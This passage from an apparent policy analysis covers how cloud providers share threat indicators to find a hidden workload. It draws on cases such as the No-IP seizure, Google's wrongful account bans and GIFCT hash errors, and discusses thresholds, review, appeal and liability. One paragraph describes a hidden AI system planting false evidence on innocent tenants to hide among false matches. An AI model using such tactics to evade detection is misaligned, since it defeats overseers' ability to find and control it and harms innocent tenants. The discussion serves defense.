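Responding too broadly to accurate indicators can also hurt innocent people. No-IP gives home users and small businesses a fixed name, called a hostname, for a computer whose internet address keeps changing. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that in June 2014, Microsoft told a US court that criminals were using more than 18,400 of No-IP's hostnames. The court let Microsoft take over 23 of No-IP's domains without telling No-IP first.

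Microsoft planned to block the criminals' hostnames and let all other traffic through, but its servers could not handle the load. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working, which cut off 1.8 million customer websites and devices. The civil liberties group EFF called the seizure "99.6% overbroad". No-IP had all its domains back after three days, but the last users waited nearly a week to get back online (Lemos, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, 2014).

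The security company Kaspersky found that the seizure disrupted about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups the company was tracking, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure Of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals & Innocents Alike*. Microsoft had argued for secrecy because the criminals would flee if they heard about the case. EFF replied that this was a reason to keep the case from the criminals but not from No-IP. Microsoft later accepted that No-IP had not been knowingly involved.

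No-IP says that a quick call or email to its abuse team would have removed the hostnames. The company had an interest in saying so, but Microsoft could easily have tested the claim. Small hosts that resell a larger cloud's machines are in a similar position to No-IP. If the larger cloud suspends a reseller's whole account because of one coordinator, all of the reseller's other customers go offline too.

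### Parents whom Google reported

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and his phone automatically copied the pictures to Google. Google's software flagged them as possible child abuse, and a human reviewer would then have checked them. Google closed his account and reported him. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes his case and a similar one involving a father in Houston.

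The police cleared both men, but Google refused to restore their accounts. The father in San Francisco lost more than ten years of email and photos. He also lost his phone number, which was with Google, so the investigator who cleared him could not reach him. He considered suing but decided it was probably not worth $7,000. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* quotes a later Times report about a mother in Colorado who got her account back after four months, when the newspaper raised her case with Google.

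Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* says the company has an "incredibly low false positive rate" when it matches known images, and that its child safety staff review appeals. Google disabled 270,487 accounts between January 2020 and June 2022. If even one in 1,000 of those decisions was wrong, about 270 people wrongly lost their accounts.

The fathers' pictures were new, so no list of known images contained them. Google had human review and an appeals process, but its reviewers misjudged why the fathers had taken the pictures. An analyst at Cloud A would have a similar problem, because flow records show that a tenant contacted the coordinator but not why.

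Even when a file really is illegal, its owner may not know. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended a developer who had uploaded a widely used AI training dataset without knowing that it contained abuse images. A cloud tenant could similarly install a public program, unaware that it contained part of a hidden workload.

### Errors in the terrorism database

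The shared terrorism database has some of the few published error figures for this kind of scheme. GIFCT (2022) reported that by late 2022, at least one other member had commented on 34,014 of its hashes, or 1.63 percent of the total. A member thought the material did not meet the criteria for about 2,000 of those hashes, or 6 percent. GIFCT warns against applying that rate to the whole database, because members did not choose those hashes at random. Many of the disputes reflected differences between companies' policies.

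Some entries were plainly wrong, such as two hashes of a harmless music video. Several members checked random samples of their own entries and found very few mistakes, but these checks were not independent. Members also could not check some hashes because they had deleted the original files. GIFCT generally leaves such hashes in the database. Cloud providers would have the same problem if the provider that shared an indicator deleted its logs while the indicator was still in use, so that provider should keep the evidence for as long as anyone relies on the indicator.

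GIFCT (2025) announced that during 2025 it would carry out researchers' recommendations for making the database more accurate and transparent. At the end of that year, other members still rarely gave feedback.

### Planting false evidence

Someone who wanted a rival's service suspended could create false matches on purpose. They could write the rival's address into a malicious program and wait for an analyst to find it. They could also use a machine already known for attacks to visit the rival's public website, which would put the rival's address in the flow records. A hidden AI system could use the same methods on thousands of innocent tenants to make its own parts harder to find among the false matches.

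Analysts can defend against the second trick by checking which side opened the connection. A public website accepts connections from strangers, whereas a helper program usually opens the connection to its coordinator. The check fails if the coordinator opens the connections to its helpers.

Members could also rate one another on the share of their past indicators that proved correct. A simple formula that allows for short records is (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *r* of a member's *n* indicators were right. A member with three correct indicators out of three scores 80 percent, and one with 95 out of 100 scores 94 percent. Since a dishonest member could build up a high score by sharing genuine indicators over time, the score should affect how soon others investigate a warning but never replace the investigation.

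Expiry dates protect whoever gets an address next, if members agree not to act against its holder after the date passes.

Analysts can also remove values they know to be harmless, such as the addresses of search engines and software update services. Lists of these values go out of date too, so their entries also need expiry dates. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a domain used as a placeholder in more than 1,700 code repositories had begun serving malicious content to Windows users.

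Publishing the details of these defenses would help people evade them. BSR warned that openness about Lantern might help malicious users manipulate it. BSR also recommended that experts review high-risk signals, or that members complete a checklist before uploading them.

### Watching, limiting or suspending

A provider that finds a match can watch the tenant, limit what it does or suspend it. Suppose that a stronger response would cost an innocent tenant an extra *C*, and would prevent extra harm *B* if the tenant does belong to the workload. The stronger response is worthwhile if the chance that the tenant belongs to the workload is above *C* / (*C* + *B*). The dollar figures here are invented:

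| Response | Cost to an innocent tenant | Harm prevented if the match is right | Certainty needed to go beyond the milder response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch: keep logs longer and have an analyst look | $10 | $500 | 2% |
| Limit: block traffic with the coordinator and orders for new GPUs | $2,000 | $4,000 | 36% |
| Suspend: stop all the tenant's machines | $20,000 | $5,000 | 95% |

With these figures, the single indicator in the first example justifies only watching the tenant, because it was right just 17 percent of the time. Suspension needs 95 percent certainty because limiting the tenant already prevents most of the harm. If the provider had no way to limit the tenant, 82 percent would be enough.

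At a hospital, a wrong suspension could leave doctors without patient records. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals postponed operations. If a wrong suspension cost $5 million, the provider would need to be 99.98 percent certain before suspending the workload, and even the best pair of indicators in the first table gives only 99.95 percent certainty. But if the workload was disabling equipment at another hospital and only suspension would stop it, delay might cost $5 million too. The provider should then suspend it at about 50 percent certainty. Money is a crude measure of patients' lives, but neither suspending nor waiting is always the cautious choice.

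Providers can often avoid the choice by acting against particular machines. Cloud B could stop the 16 GPUs and revoke the stolen key without affecting the architecture firm's older machines. If the customer were a hospital, Cloud B could call the technical staff on duty, who might know within minutes whether they had ordered the machines. It should pause machines rather than delete them, so it can reverse a mistake.

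Limiting a tenant may also alert the operator, so providers may prefer to only watch the tenant until the joint shutdown, even when they are fairly sure about it.

### When there is no time for review

A careful review takes hours and a workload can move in minutes, but false matches also waste time in an emergency. If each match takes an analyst ten minutes, 20 analysts will need ten hours to review all 1,200. If software first removes the machines that do not match a good second indicator, the same analysts can finish in less than two hours.

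Emergency sharing can also be careful. When GIFCT's members sampled their own entries, they found those added during emergencies as accurate as the rest. But these members could look at the video itself, and cloud analysts would have less evidence.

Providers could let software limit a tenant immediately and require a person to review the case within an hour. They could reserve suspension before review for cases where limiting the tenant would not prevent serious harm. A named employee would have to renew the suspension every few hours. If nobody renewed it, the provider would go back to limiting the tenant.

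### Notice and appeal

A provider normally owes an innocent tenant an explanation, but explaining too early could warn the operator. Cloud B should therefore use contact details that the architecture firm gave before the suspicious activity began, because the intruder may control the account's current email address. If the account itself looks fake, the provider could delay notice until the joint shutdown, up to a fixed limit such as 24 hours. It should also make sure that suspending the account does not cut off the only way to reach the tenant.

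EU law already requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms. It requires an internal appeals process only of online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, so customers of most cloud providers would have one only if the provider chose to offer it.

The person reviewing an appeal should not have made the original decision, and should be able to consider evidence from outside the logs, such as a purchase order for the machines. A hidden operator can also appeal, and can use a language model to write a convincing letter, so the reviewer should confirm important claims independently. TCG's *Reputational Denial of Service* describes a client whose website was wrongly added to a phishing blocklist and whose appeal was approved within 90 minutes, apparently automatically. The quick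 approval helped an innocent company, but a criminal might have received it too.

### Corrections that reach everyone

MeetingTV's chief executive told Axios that getting unblocked was "laborious and often impossible because there are hundreds of lists". Most of the security companies he contacted did not answer or said their customers would expect them to keep blocking the domains. VirusTotal collects verdicts from many security vendors but cannot change them, so in *False Positive Contacts* it tells people whose files or web addresses its scans wrongly flag to contact each vendor.

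A tracing scheme could spare tenants this work by numbering every indicator and recording who received it. If Cloud B withdrew an indicator, the center's software would alert all recipients, and each would have to review any tenant it had limited or suspended because of that indicator. GIFCT's members learn of a removal only the next time they open the database, which would be too slow for a hospital. The threat-data project abuse.ch lists recent removals on its *False Positives* page in a form other companies' software can read.

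The center could also review matches and handle appeals for small members. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) raises concerns about their limited capacity for review.

### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose Cloud A suspends a hospital's account because of a mistaken warning from Cloud B. The hospital has a contract only with Cloud A, which may blame Cloud B. The 2015 Act may protect Cloud B from liability for sharing the indicator, but it may not protect Cloud A from liability for the suspension. Cloud contracts often limit damages to about a year's fees, so a hospital that pays $20,000 a month might recover only $240,000 of a $5 million loss.

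Suing the source of the warning is also difficult. Koi has asked the court to dismiss MeetingTV's case, arguing that security research is protected speech and that its report never accused MeetingTV itself of hacking. The speech defense might be weaker for Cloud B, because a private warning between competitors contributes less to public debate than a published report.

The members could agree in advance on who is responsible for a false match. The originating provider would be responsible for the accuracy of its evidence and for prompt corrections, and the provider that suspended a tenant would be accountable to that tenant for the decision. The members could also pay into a fund that compensates innocent tenants without a lawsuit. A small business would benefit more from a few thousand dollars within a month than from the right to sue two of the world's largest companies.
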